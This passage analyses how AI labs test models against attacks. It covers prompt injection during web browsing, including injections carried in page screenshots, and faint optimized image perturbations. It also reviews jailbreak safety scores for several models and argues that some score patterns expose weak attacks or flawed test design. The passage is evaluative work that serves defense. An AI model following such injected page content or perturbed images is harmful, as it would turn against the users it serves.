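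None of the 1,100 attack attempts in web browsing succeeded. The attacks came from tests against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who adapts to the new safeguards could do better. If they had instead been a random sample of all possible attacks, the true success rate would very likely be below 0.3%.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states a norm limit for its robustness tests, even where the model receives images. Some of the browsing attacks reach Claude in screenshots of the page. OpenAI's image tests combine pictures and text into a request that the model should refuse, and measure whether the answer is safe. These tests cover the visible content of images, including text. They leave open whether a faint optimized perturbation in an innocent-looking picture could change the model's behavior, which is the one question a norm-limited test would address directly.

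The choice of attacks can greatly change a model's safety score. In a report from outside the companies, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several leading models of January 2026. On text, GPT-5.2 gave safe answers to 91.59% of ordinary harmful requests but scored 54.26% under attack. On images combined with text, it scored higher under attack (97.24%) than without attack (92.14%).

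An attacker who can leave a request unchanged can always do at least as well as the plain request. A higher safety score under attack must therefore come from using different requests or from attacks that made the requests easier to refuse. Grok 4.1 Fast scored slightly higher under attack, 68.34% compared with 67.97%. Ma and colleagues interpret this as a sign of shallow safeguards that attacks barely affect, but weak attacks or an easier set of requests would produce the same pattern. With a norm limit, the unaltered image is always allowed, so a robust accuracy above the ordinary accuracy would reveal a mistake in the test.
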